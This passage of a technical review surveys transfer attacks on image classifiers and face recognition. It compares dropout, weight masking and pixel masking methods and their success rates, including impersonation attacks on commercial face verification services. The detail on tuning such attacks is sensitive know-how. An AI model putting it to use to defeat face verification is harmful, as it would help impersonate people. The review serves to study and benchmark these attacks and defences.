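Results for skip scaling may not carry over to dropout, because attacks on residual networks can exploit their skip connections, which Inception-v3 and VGG-16 don't have. *Adversarial Attack via Dual-Stage Network Erosion* (Duan, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended Ghost Networks by altering the surrogate in two stages while still attacking one copy per step. On residual networks, it significantly improved transfer by biasing each block towards its skip connection, using about as much computation as earlier methods. That improvement comes from a systematic change to the network as well as from random variety. Skip scaling doesn't add this bias, since its factors average 1, but it still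 acts directly on the connections that seem to matter most for transfer.

### A re-test of dropout itself

Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, tested dropout by placing a dropout layer with a drop rate of 0.012 after every activation function in VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Their targeted attack ran for 100 steps on 1,000 images, with $\epsilon = 16$. The baseline already included momentum, input diversity and copies of the image at several brightness scales.

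| Surrogate | Target | Without dropout (%) | With dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 22.9 | 29.9 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Dropout on VGG-16 raised the success rate on all three targets by five to seven points. Li and colleagues had not tried dropout on VGG-16, so this result is better evidence for the method than another test on an Inception model. The result also shows that dropout can improve a targeted attack that already varies the image.

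On Inception-v3, dropout gave no benefit. The decrease from 3.7% to 2.5% amounts to only 12 images and could be chance, but the decrease from 5.9% to 1.5% amounts to 44 images and probably isn't.

The drop rate is a likely cause. Li and colleagues had set 0.006 for Inception-v3, so this test used twice their rate. Inception-v3 is also much deeper than VGG-16, so the masks have more chances to block the gradient. VGG-16 has 15 activation layers in a row, and at a drop rate of 0.012 a path with one unit in each layer survives 83% of the time. The longest path through Inception-v3 has 47 activation layers and survives only 57% of the time, compared with 75% at a rate of 0.006. The test is therefore weak evidence of how dropout at a suitable rate would work on Inception-v3, but it does show that a rate that helps one network can easily harm another.

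Wang, Wu and Chen make this sensitivity their main criticism of Ghost Networks. They argue that random removal can damage important parts of a surrogate, so an attacker has to tune the drop rate for each architecture. They show that the success rate of Ghost Networks falls sharply as the share of dropped parameters rises from 0.1 to 0.9. But even 0.1 is about eight times the drop rate in their main tests, so this fall is unsurprising. Comparing drop rates of 0.003 and 0.03 would better show how carefully an attacker needs to tune the rate.

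Skip scaling did better in the same study. With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate by 1.6 to 15.5 points in all six surrogate-target pairs tested.

The results were weaker when Wang, Wu and Chen attacked several surrogates at once and mixed the two methods. They took four convolutional networks with distinct designs, attacked three at a time and tested on the remaining one. Ghost networks raised the average success rate only from 75.2% to 76.6%, and success fell on two of the four targets. In a similar test with four more closely related networks, the average rose from 57.7% to 60.7%, but success again fell on two targets.

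These gains are much smaller than the 7.0 to 12.5 points that Li and colleagues found with ensembles. The attacks differ in several ways, including the goal, the perturbation limit and the baseline. Li and colleagues added ghost networks to plain MI-FGSM, while Wang, Wu and Chen added them to an attack that already used several image transformations. The benefits of random copies and those transformations may partly overlap.

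The gains were more consistent on targets that were very different from the surrogates. When Wang, Wu and Chen attacked four convolutional networks together, ghost networks raised the success rate on all seven vision transformers and other non-convolutional models they tested. The average rose from 27.8% to 31.9% on these models and from 34.7% to 40.7% on two adversarially trained models.

The benefit almost disappeared when the surrogates were adversarially trained. Wang, Wu and Chen attacked three such residual networks and tested the images on 13 targets. Ghost networks changed the success rate by less than 2.5 points on 12 targets and lowered it from 21.9% to 16.8% on the other, an ordinary ResNet-50. This may be because adversarial training had already made the surrogates' loss smoother, leaving less for the random copies to improve.

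## Does it improve transfer to unseen face recognition models?

The evidence that dropout improves transfer is clearer for face recognition than for image classification. Zhong and Deng's DFANet (dropout face attacking network) raised the success rate for every combination of surrogate and target they tested, even when the attack already used momentum and input diversity. It improved that stronger attack much less than a plain one, and a later test with fewer steps found a smaller benefit.

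### How face verification works

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. These people are usually not in the training data, so the system cannot pick from a list of known names. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the open-set case. Closed-set systems are given every identity in advance and classify faces much as ImageNet models classify objects. Open-set systems were more vulnerable than closed-set systems in *FACESEC*'s tests.

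An open-set system turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of one person and different for photographs of two people. Zhong and Deng scale every embedding to length 1 and measure the distance between them:

$$d(a, b) = \| f(a) - f(b) \|_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Here $f(a)$ is the embedding of photograph $a$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. Many systems use the cosine directly, which gives the same decisions because the distance falls as the cosine rises.

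The system accepts the pair as a match if the distance is below a threshold. Its operator chooses the threshold to give a particular false acceptance rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but rejects more genuine matches. Zhong and Deng set each model's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.001 on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection. The LFW test has 3,000 pairs of different people, so this rate corresponds to three false matches, and each threshold depends on very few photographs.

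Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) class a rate of one in a thousand (0.001) as a medium-security setting in *Breaking High Confidence*. For comparison, the US standards agency NIST reports verification results at a rate of one in a million.

An attacker can alter a photograph of one person so that it matches another person, which is called impersonation, or so that it no longer matches the person it shows, which is called dodging. Impersonation corresponds to a targeted attack on a classifier, and Zhong and Deng use it for their main tests.

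### Attacking features instead of labels

Developers often train face recognition models as classifiers over the people in the training set, so an attacker could try to use those labels. The difficulty is that the person to impersonate usually has no label. Zhong and Deng tried the attack anyway, using whichever label the surrogate predicted for that person's photograph. They compared it with a feature-level attack, which reduces the distance between the embeddings directly. If $z$ is a photograph of the person to impersonate, each step is

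$$x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^* - \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x \| f(x_t^*) - f(z) \|_2 \right) \right\}$$

This is I-FGSM with a step size of 1 and with the embedding distance in place of the classification loss.

The comparison used four ResNet-50 models, each trained on a different face database: WebFace, IMDb-Face, VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M. Each model served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three, giving 12 surrogate-target pairs. With $\epsilon = 10$ and 13 steps, the feature-level attack succeeded more often than the label-level attack in all 12 pairs, with an average success rate of 27.8% compared with 11.2%.

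Zhong and Deng suggest that face models share more in their embeddings than in their labels. The results for individual surrogates fit this. The label-level attack had an average success rate of 25.3% with the VGGFace2 model as surrogate, but only 1.5% with the WebFace model. The photographs to impersonate came from VGGFace2, so that surrogate may have had labels for the people in them. Even with that surrogate, attacking features doubled the success rate to 50.7%.

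### Adding dropout

DFANet masks the outputs of the convolutional layers, and both photographs pass through the same sub-network at each step. With mask $r_t$, the attack therefore follows the gradient of

$$\| f(x_t^*; r_t) - f(z; r_t) \|_2$$

If the attacker masked only the altered photograph, part of the distance would come from the mask rather than the difference between the faces. The gradient would then partly compensate for the mask, which would be gone at the next step.

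For the main tests, Zhong and Deng combined 100 photographs from MS-Celeb-1M with 100 from VGGFace2 to make 10,000 impersonation pairs. Before the attack, the models classified every pair as different people. The perturbation limit was again $\epsilon = 10$.

They attacked three groups of four models. The first group is the four ResNet-50 models with different training databases. The second has four ResNet-50 models that differ only in their training loss. The third has four architectures: ResNet-50, SENet-50 (a ResNet-50 variant that learns how much weight to give each channel), MobileNet and Inception-ResNet. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the 12 surrogate-target combinations in each group.

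| Attack | Different training data | Different training loss | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feature-level attack | 27.8 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| Plain with dropout | 63.5 | 64.4 | 48.1 |
| Momentum | 39.1 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Momentum with dropout | 85.2 | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 78.7 | 85.6 | 81.9 |
| Momentum, input diversity and dropout | 88.3 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

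Dropout more than doubled the plain attack's success rate in every group. For attacks transferred from the WebFace model to the IMDb-Face model, for example, the rate rose from 11.10% to 46.81%. When the attack already used momentum and input diversity, dropout raised the rate only from 73.92% to 85.57%.

Dropout still improved on this stronger baseline in all 36 combinations, by 0.5 to 13.8 percentage points. The smallest gain came where the baseline already succeeded 99.0% of the time. Several baselines are close to 100%, so the failure rate is a useful second measure. Dropout cut the average failure rate by 45% in the first group and by about 35% in the other two.

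The 10,000 pairs contain only 200 different photographs, so they are much less informative than 10,000 independent pairs. The consistency across models is therefore better evidence than the sample size.

### Momentum and input diversity

Adding momentum raised the success rate more with dropout than without it. In the group with different training data, the gain was 21.8 points with dropout and 11.3 points without. The pattern was the same in the other two groups.

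A likely reason is that momentum averages gradients over dropout masks. Without momentum, earlier sub-networks affect the attack only through the changes they have already made to the image. Each pixel value can move at most 10 from its original value, in steps of 1. Once it reaches the limit, further steps in the same direction change nothing, and a few steps in the other direction undo the earlier ones. The final image therefore mostly reflects the most recent sub-networks.

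Whether dropout works better than input diversity depends on the surrogate. In the architecture group, when both attacks also used momentum, dropout reached 92.6% against 87.0% for input diversity with the ResNet-50 surrogate, but only 51.5% against 75.8% with MobileNet. This may explain why dropout looks weaker in that group overall, since the other two groups use only ResNet-50 surrogates. Combining the two methods gave the highest average in every group.

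### The best drop rate

Attack success first rises and then falls as the drop rate increases. Zhong and Deng measured this curve for each of the four architectures, starting from the attack with momentum and input diversity. They chose rates of 0.1 for ResNet-50 and SENet-50, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet. ResNet-50 and SENet-50 have similar designs, and their curves were also similar.

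Skip connections may explain part of the difference, because they let the signal in a ResNet bypass the masked layers. The original MobileNet has no skip connections and 27 convolutional layers in a row. At a drop rate of 0.1, a path with one unit in each layer survives 6% of the time, compared with 50% at 0.025. But skip connections cannot explain all of the difference, because Inception-ResNet also has them and still needed a lower rate than ResNet-50.

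Zhong and Deng seem to have chosen these rates based on transfer among the same models used in the architecture comparison. A real attacker has no access to the target and would have to tune the rate on other models, so the gains reported for those models may be slightly overstated. The accuracy rule from Ghost Networks avoids this problem.

### Does the gain come from extra steps?

DFANet ran for 1,500 steps. The plain attack ran for about 13 steps in the earlier comparison with label-level attacks, and its scores there are identical to those in the main results. DFANet therefore had about 115 times as many steps, so the comparison behind the jump from 11.10% to 46.81% looks unfair.

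A further experiment by Zhong and Deng largely answers this objection. They crafted images on the WebFace ResNet-50 using between 13 and 1,500 steps, and the success rates of the plain and momentum attacks barely changed. So extra steps alone do not explain dropout's advantage over these attacks, at least for this surrogate.

The baseline with momentum and input diversity is a harder case because it does improve with more steps. Dropout hurts it in short runs but helps it in long ones. With 13 steps, the attack averages over only 13 masks and 13 image transformations, so the second source of randomness probably makes the attack direction too noisy. After hundreds of steps, much of that noise averages out and the added variety can help.

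When both versions ran for 1,500 steps, the one with dropout did better. But the main results do not include the baseline's step count. If the baseline ran for far fewer steps, some of the average gain of five to ten points comes from the extra steps.

Zhong and Deng also compared DFANet with the skip gradient method, which gives more weight to gradients that flow through skip connections and makes the same change to the surrogate at every step. They added each method to the plain feature-level attack, ran both attacks for 1,500 steps, and tested the images on nine unseen models and two face collections. DFANet disrupted verification more, even though they had tuned the skip gradient method on one of those collections. This supports changing the surrogate from step to step, although the two methods also differ in the kind of change they make.

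The embedding distances are consistent with the overfitting explanation. Over 100 pairs, the plain attack brought the two faces much closer together on the surrogate than on three unseen models. With dropout, momentum and input diversity, the distance increased on the surrogate and decreased on the unseen models, so the distances were nearly equal.

### Face++ and the TALFW dataset

Zhong and Deng also tested the attack on Face++, a commercial face recognition service. They used three sets of surrogates, each with three ResNet-50 models trained on the same database with different losses. All the attacks used momentum and input diversity. The table shows the success rates in percent, first without dropout and then with it.

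| Surrogates' training data | False acceptance rate 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 80.5 → 83.8 | 67.2 → 69.8 | 51.9 → 56.7 |
| VGGFace2 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 77.0 → 80.5 | 67.2 → 71.3 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 83.6 → 88.4 | 76.3 → 81.7 | 68.5 → 73.7 |

Dropout raised success rates by 1.8 to 5.4 points. The published rates are all multiples of 0.1%, to within rounding, which suggests that each test used about 1,000 pairs. With that many independent pairs, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could account for the smallest gains. The results at the three thresholds also come from the same images, so the table contains three tests rather than nine. Still, all three sets of surrogates improved, even though these attacks already combined several models.

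This is the best evidence on a deployed system, because it compares the same attack with and without dropout. Tightening the operator's threshold from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowered the success rate by 15 to 29 points, far more than dropout raised it.

The better-known result is TALFW, short for Transferable Adversarial LFW. Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 photographs in LFW and left its 6,000 test pairs otherwise unchanged. They made the changes on aligned faces, then mapped them back onto the original photographs. The table gives verification accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

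| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82 | 63.45 |

These results show that transfer attacks could seriously disrupt commercial services in 2020 without any queries to guide the attack, but not how much dropout contributed. Zhong and Deng crafted the images on their own private models, combined dropout with their other transfer methods, and did not make a version without dropout. On Face++, the attack was already strong before they added dropout, so the other methods may account for most of TALFW's effect. The services may also have changed their models since then.

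TALFW can also test defences. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 54.15% on it. Heavy JPEG compression raised this to 73.93%, blurring to 77.95% and adversarial training to 82.17%. Selective Dropout, which switches off the filters that attacks affect most, raised it to 72.77%. All four defences kept accuracy on the original LFW above 99%. The images in TALFW are fixed, so these scores do not measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who expected them.

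### A later test with newer models

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compared their own attack, Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), with DFANet as a baseline. They used IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace as surrogates. They limited each attack to $\epsilon = 10$ and 200 steps, and set the threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.001. The table gives average success rates on LFW, in percent. The first column covers attacks on the three ordinary models other than the surrogate, and the second covers adversarially trained versions of all four.

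| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feature-level attack | 23.6 | 7.5 |
| DFANet | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Input diversity | 42.2 | 19.5 |
| DPA | 80.8 | 55.1 |

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs, bringing the total to 56 comparisons. DFANet beat the plain attack in all of them, but input diversity beat DFANet in 54. The two exceptions were both attacks from IR152 on IRSE50.

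This independent test supports the claim that dropout helps, but the gain of about ten points on ordinary targets is much smaller than the 29 to 40 points in the original study. A likely reason is the number of steps, since Zhong and Deng used 1,500. The drop rate may also matter, because the best rate varies between architectures and Zhou and colleagues do not list theirs. They also seem to have tested dropout without momentum, which made it much more effective in the original study. The result is therefore a fair measure of what dropout alone adds to a short attack, but it probably understates what dropout can do when it is well tuned and combined with momentum.

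DFANet rarely succeeded against adversarially trained targets. Its highest success rate on LFW was 28.0%, from IRSE50 to the adversarially trained version of the same network. From MobileFace to the adversarially trained IR152, its success rate was 3.6%, compared with 2.5% for the plain attack.

DPA does much better, but it needs more training and more computation per step. It continues training the surrogate from its existing weights, trains another copy from random weights, and saves both at intervals. With the published settings, this gives about 17 networks, and the attack targets all of them at every step. DPA also alters the networks' internal outputs at each step, in the direction that makes the attack harder.

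Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of DPA separately, with MobileFace as the surrogate. On the three ordinary targets, the plain attack averaged 28.7%. Attacking the saved networks raised this to 65.0%, and adding the internal changes raised it to 85.6%. The second gain is relevant to dropout, which also disturbs a network's internal outputs, but at random rather than deliberately. Replacing DPA's internal changes with dropout masks on the same saved networks would show whether the deliberate choice matters. It would also be fairer than comparing DPA with DFANet, since DPA computes about 17 gradients per step and DFANet only one.

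### Face attacks since 2025

Later papers on face attacks do not always include dropout as a baseline. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) uses momentum, input diversity and a method that hides random facial landmarks. Its proposed attack first collects gradients from slightly altered photographs to find facial features that other models might rely on, then attacks those features together. When impersonation images made using FaceNet were tested on ArcFace, the success rate was 23.9% with momentum, 31.9% with the proposed attack, and 41.5% when input diversity was added to that attack.

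All of these attacks ran for only ten steps. Dropout made Zhong and Deng's strongest baseline worse at ten steps, so testing DFANet in this comparison with the same number would probably have revealed little about its potential.

Other recent attacks use image-generating diffusion models to change a face's appearance instead of adding noise within a fixed limit per pixel. *Adv-TGD* (2026) crafts its images on three separate surrogate models and tests them on a fourth. *DiffAttack* (2026) reports strong transfer at a false acceptance rate of 0.01, which is ten times as lenient as the rate in the DFANet tests.

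Success rates from such studies are not comparable with DFANet's, because Zhong and Deng started only from pairs that the models had correctly told apart. In the *Adv-TGD* tests, the models matched even unaltered photographs to the wrong person 4.3% of the time on average, and MobileFace did so 13.6% of the time on CelebA-HQ.

### What preprocessing does to transfer

A deployed system finds the face in a photograph, crops and resizes it, and usually aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions before passing it to the recognition model. An adversarial change has to still work after these steps, and the attacker may not know how the target system performs them.

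*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of preprocessing by crafting and testing images on the same recognition model. It covered three dodging attacks and seven face detectors. When the detector was the same in crafting and testing, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. With a different detector, the success rate fell as low as 22%. The resizing method made little difference.

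Croft and colleagues recovered part of the loss by varying the crop and resizing during the attack. In one case, this raised the success rate with an unseen detector from 66% to 90%.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found a similar problem in how researchers test face attacks. Many studies resize the whole photograph, whereas a deployed system would align and crop the face. With MI-FGSM at $\epsilon = 16$, the average dodging rate on unseen models fell from 54.8% with resized whole photographs to 24.4% with the same images aligned.

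Resampling was the main cause. Resizing a photograph samples it only at certain points, and fine noise can depend on exactly where they fall. Shifting these points by half an output pixel lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. If the surrogate and target sample the image at the same points, part of the apparent transfer between them comes from this overlap. Parlayıcı and colleagues largely removed the loss by including alignment in the attack, which raised the success rate on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%.

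Match thresholds that are too loose can also make impersonation look easier. Since 2021, researchers have reused four threshold values that should give a false acceptance rate of 1%. On whole photographs, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the actual rate was between 2.3% and 5.4%. With corrected thresholds, the success rate of one published impersonation attack fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

Neither study tested a dropout attack. Dropout changes the network but leaves the image's sampling points unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to keep an attack effective under different preprocessing. Input diversity changes the sampling at each step, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found that alignment barely weakened the attack when it used input diversity. This is a practical reason to combine dropout with input diversity, even where dropout alone does well against other models.

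The dodging results may not fully apply to impersonation. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two impersonation attacks with corrected thresholds and found no clear loss from alignment in either. But both attacks change a face's makeup and depend little on the exact sampling points, whereas DFANet adds noise to individual pixels.

In Zhong and Deng's tests between their own models, shared preprocessing could have raised success rates both with and without dropout. This is less of a concern in the Face++ test because the service processed the images itself. Dropout's gain on Face++ was smaller than most of its gains for the same kind of attack between the researchers' own models, but the Face++ attacks used three surrogates, while the others used one at a time.

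## Is it better to drop weights, patches or something else?

In targeted attacks from ResNet-50, dropping weights has worked better than dropping activations (the outputs of a network's units), which has worked better than dropping pixels. This ranking comes from a single research group. The most useful weights to drop each control a whole channel of activations, so dropping weights is more like dropping activations than it sounds. In vision transformers, attackers can also drop attention heads or image patches, but how much that helps by itself is less clear.

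### Random masks on weights

Su and colleagues posted their attack in 2025 as *A Simple DropConnect Approach to Transfer-based Targeted Attack*, then later revised the paper and renamed the attack RaPA. The revised paper starts from the pilot test described earlier, which showed that an attack's success on ResNet-50 can depend largely on 0.5% of the model's weights. RaPA therefore removes weights at random while crafting the image.

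The first version of the RaPA paper had a different pilot test and explanation. Su and colleagues took finished adversarial images from three attacks and reset random pixels to their original values. Targeted success fell clearly once they reset more than 20% of the pixels. They concluded that the pixels of an adversarial change depend heavily on one another, much as units can in a network trained without dropout. But resetting pixels also weakens the change, so success should fall even if every pixel works independently. Shrinking the whole change by a matching amount would have been a useful control. RaPA's success rates on convolutional targets are the same in both versions, so the attack itself seems unchanged.

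For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, each pass through the surrogate uses

$$W' = M_W \odot W, \qquad b' = M_b \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each entry of the masks $M_W$ and $M_b$ is 0 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. RaPA masks the scale and shift parameters of normalisation layers in the same way and leaves convolutions intact. It draws new masks for every pass.

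### Which layers to mask

ResNet-50 has only one linear layer, the final classifier, so on this surrogate RaPA acts almost entirely through the normalisation layers. Su and colleagues masked each kind of layer separately. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, averaged over 16 models, including the surrogate. The first row, for comparison, uses the stronger form of input diversity without masks.

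| Layers masked | ResNet-50 surrogate | Vision transformer surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 17.2 |
| Linear | 41.1 | 63.9 |
| Normalisation | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Normalisation and linear (RaPA) | 72.4 | 65.2 |
| Convolutions | 65.1 | – |
| All three | 69.2 | – |

Masking ResNet-50's final layer alone did not help, which agrees with Li and colleagues' experience of dropout near the output.

The result for normalisation layers makes more sense in light of what their parameters do. In test mode, batch normalisation turns a channel's input $u$ into

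$$\gamma \, \frac{u - m}{s} + \beta$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and training has set the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. If a mask sets $\gamma$ to zero, the channel outputs the constant $\beta$ everywhere and no longer carries any information about the image. Masking $\gamma$ therefore amounts to dropping a whole channel of activations.

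ResNet-50 has 26,560 of these channels, so it has 53,120 scale and shift parameters, about 0.2% of its 25.6 million weights. At a drop rate of 0.05, each pass switches off about 1,300 channels.

Masking convolution weights spreads the disturbance more evenly than dropping whole channels. If a channel sums many contributions of similar size and random sign, dropping 5% of its weights changes its output by roughly $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 22\%$ of its usual size. Dropping 5% of all channels causes the same root-mean-square change, but it removes those channels entirely and leaves the other 95% untouched. This may be one reason why the two kinds of mask perform differently. Su and colleagues suggest that another reason is that convolutional weights are sparser and may depend less on one another. The drop rate could also matter, because RaPA uses one rate for every layer it masks, and convolutions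 may need a different one.

RaPA does not rescale the remaining weights, so its masks also change ResNet-50 systematically. A gradient path through one block crosses three normalisation layers and survives with probability $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$, while most skip connections have no masks. The average gradient therefore shifts towards the skip connections, which Duan and colleagues found useful in itself. This shift cannot be the main reason for RaPA's success, because RaPA also works well from Inception-v3, which has no skip connections.

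On the vision transformer, masking linear layers worked better than masking normalisation layers. Linear layers hold most of a transformer's weights, including those used for attention, so here RaPA removes individual connections.

### Weights, activations or pixels

The first version of the paper also tested ordinary dropout on ResNet-50's intermediate activations, along with masks on the pixels of the adversarial change. The table again gives the average targeted success rate (%) over the 16 models.

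| What the attack drops | With ordinary input diversity | With stronger input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8 | 42.0 |
| Pixels of the adversarial change | 38.7 | 48.7 |
| Activations | 60.0 | 63.0 |

RaPA's 72.4% on the same models is 9.4 points above the best result for activations.

The gains from dropping activations matter in their own right because few studies of image classifiers test dropout itself. They are 33.2 and 21.0 points, compared with the five to seven points Wang, Wu and Chen gained by adding dropout to VGG-16. Su and colleagues ran their attacks for up to ten times as many steps and averaged several gradients per step, which should help a method that adds randomness.

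The gap between masking activations and masking weights is less certain. Su and colleagues chose RaPA's drop rate for each surrogate, but they do not list the rate for the activation masks and may have tuned it less carefully. The activation masks also remove less information, because ordinary dropout removes single positions within a channel and neighbouring positions often respond to overlapping parts of the image, whereas RaPA removes the channel at every position. Dropping whole channels of activations would test whether masking weights makes a difference.

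### Drop rate, variety and accuracy

RaPA's average success from ResNet-50 peaked at a drop rate of 0.05. Over rates from 0.01 to 0.09, the mean was 66.3% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The closest rival in the first version, clean feature mixup, averaged 66.1% by mixing the surrogate's internal features with those of unaltered images. RaPA stayed more than two points ahead at rates between 0.03 and 0.07, but it can lose its advantage outside that range. The best rate also depends on the surrogate. Su and colleagues used 0.04 for DenseNet-121, 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for the vision transformer.

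To explain the peak, they measured how varied and how accurate the masked copies of ResNet-50 were. Variety was the average KL divergence between two copies' outputs for the same image, and accuracy was the average share of images that the copies labelled correctly. Variety rose and accuracy fell as the drop rate increased, and transfer was best at an intermediate rate.

Su and colleagues conclude that RaPA does better than other attacks because its copies are varied but still useful. Their measurements support only part of this, because they compare different drop rates within RaPA rather than comparing RaPA's copies with those from other attacks. Some of the measured variety may also just be lost confidence and extra mistakes, as with the divergence used for Ghost Networks.

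### RaPA against other attacks

In the main comparison, every attack used five passes per step for up to 1,000 steps, with $\epsilon = 16$. RaPA had an average success rate of 45.0% when transferring from ResNet-50 to six transformer-based targets, compared with 33.3% for the next best attack. Success varied widely by target, ranging in the first version from 76.7% on LeViT, a transformer with some convolutional design features, to 15.7% on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

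The next table covers ten convolutional targets, including the surrogate. MUP is an attack that masks only unimportant weights.

| Surrogate | Stronger input diversity | MUP | Clean feature mixup | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.7 | 79.3 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.2 | 69.5 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 18.3 | 29.5 | 54.9 | 68.1 |

RaPA beats clean feature mixup by only 2.5 points when the surrogate is ResNet-50, where both attacks do well, but by 13.2 points when it is Inception-v3. The Inception-v3 result is notable because ordinary dropout did not help on that surrogate in Wang, Wu and Chen's test, though their drop rate may have been too high.

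RaPA also did much better than the other attacks against some defended models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RaPA fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 43.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the next best attack. Against a defence that removes noise from the image first, the rates were 25.7% and 15.2%.

The revised paper adds three newer surrogates. MambaVision-T combines attention with a different way of processing sequences, DINOv2-Large is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and ConvNeXtV2-L is a modern convolutional network.

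| Surrogate | Convolutional targets: clean feature mixup | Convolutional targets: RaPA | Transformer targets: clean feature mixup | Transformer targets: RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 12.5 | 63.8 | 40.2 | 64.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 20.0 | 41.4 | 27.7 | 49.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 20.6 | 46.4 | 28.4 | 56.7 |

Clean feature mixup fooled the surrogates at least 91.9% of the time, so its low scores on other models look like overfitting. But it is the only competing method in this test, and its settings may suit older networks better.

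Other results are less favourable to RaPA. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, it scored 58.7% from ResNet-50 to transformers, against 54.7% for FTM, a later feature-mixing attack. With CLIP as the surrogate, RaPA averaged only 11.6% on convolutional targets, not far above the best rival's 9.9%. Random masks seem to help little when the surrogate was trained very differently from the target.

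RaPA also has no clear advantage in untargeted attacks, where competing methods already succeed on nearly every image at this perturbation limit. A smaller limit would be a more informative test.

### Choosing weights by importance

RaPA masks weights regardless of their importance. Other attacks mask only weights that the surrogate can do without, to keep the altered copies accurate. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such attack, MUP, which uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how much each weight matters and masks those with low scores so that the attack does not overfit to them.

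Trained networks have more weights than they need, so an attacker can prune a surrogate in several ways without losing much quality and attack the pruned copies as an ensemble. Diversified weight pruning (DWP), from Wang, Wu and Chen, does this while protecting the necessary connections in every copy. They report that DWP improves on earlier ways of altering a surrogate, especially when the target is adversarially trained or not convolutional.

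They also ran an object detector on the finished images, and it found the attacker's chosen class more often in images from DWP than from Ghost Networks. This suggests that accurate copies push the image towards features that really belong to the class, which other models should also recognise.

Masking the important weights instead, while crafting the image, did not improve transfer, even though RaPA's pilot test seems to support it. MUP does not mask those weights, yet it raised the average success rate of attacks crafted on ResNet-50 against convolutional targets from 61.7% to 79.3%. Over-reliance on a few important weights therefore cannot fully explain why masks help.

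Random masks did better than MUP from all three convolutional surrogates, but the attacks differ in which layers they mask as well as in how they choose weights. The version of MUP that Su and colleagues used handles only convolutional layers, while RaPA masks normalisation and linear layers. In their layer test, random masks on ResNet-50's convolutions alone averaged 65.1% over the 16 models, compared with 57.3% for MUP on the same models. Random choice was therefore still about eight points better when both attacks masked convolutions, although the share of weights they mask may differ.

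Random removal does damage important parts of the surrogate, but these results weaken that objection because, at low rates, the extra variety seems to outweigh the damage.

### Dropping pixels of the image

Input dropout leaves the network alone and masks the image instead. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, set a random 10% of pixels to zero before each gradient computation. They scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, so a dropped pixel turns mid-grey. With a new mask $r_t$ at each step, the attack follows the gradient of

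$$J(r_t \odot x_t^*, \, y)$$

A dropped pixel doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and plain I-FGSM leaves it unchanged for that step.

The pixel masks in Su and colleagues' comparison work slightly differently. They apply to the adversarial change alone, so a dropped pixel returns to its original colour:

$$J(x + r_t \odot (x_t^* - x), \, y)$$

Input dropout works with any architecture, and networks tolerate it well. Xie, Wang and colleagues found that seven models kept almost the same accuracy and loss on clean images at pixel drop rates up to 0.5, far above the rates Li and colleagues could use inside the network.

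The table gives average success rates, in percent, for untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 with $\epsilon = 16$. Each column covers three target models. The combined attack uses momentum, input diversity and a method that makes the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 23.9 | 9.8 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 44.5 | 12.1 |
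| I-FGSM with input dropout | 46.0 | 15.7 |
| Combined attack | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| Combined attack with input dropout | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Combined attack with five drop rates at once | 80.9 | 67.0 |

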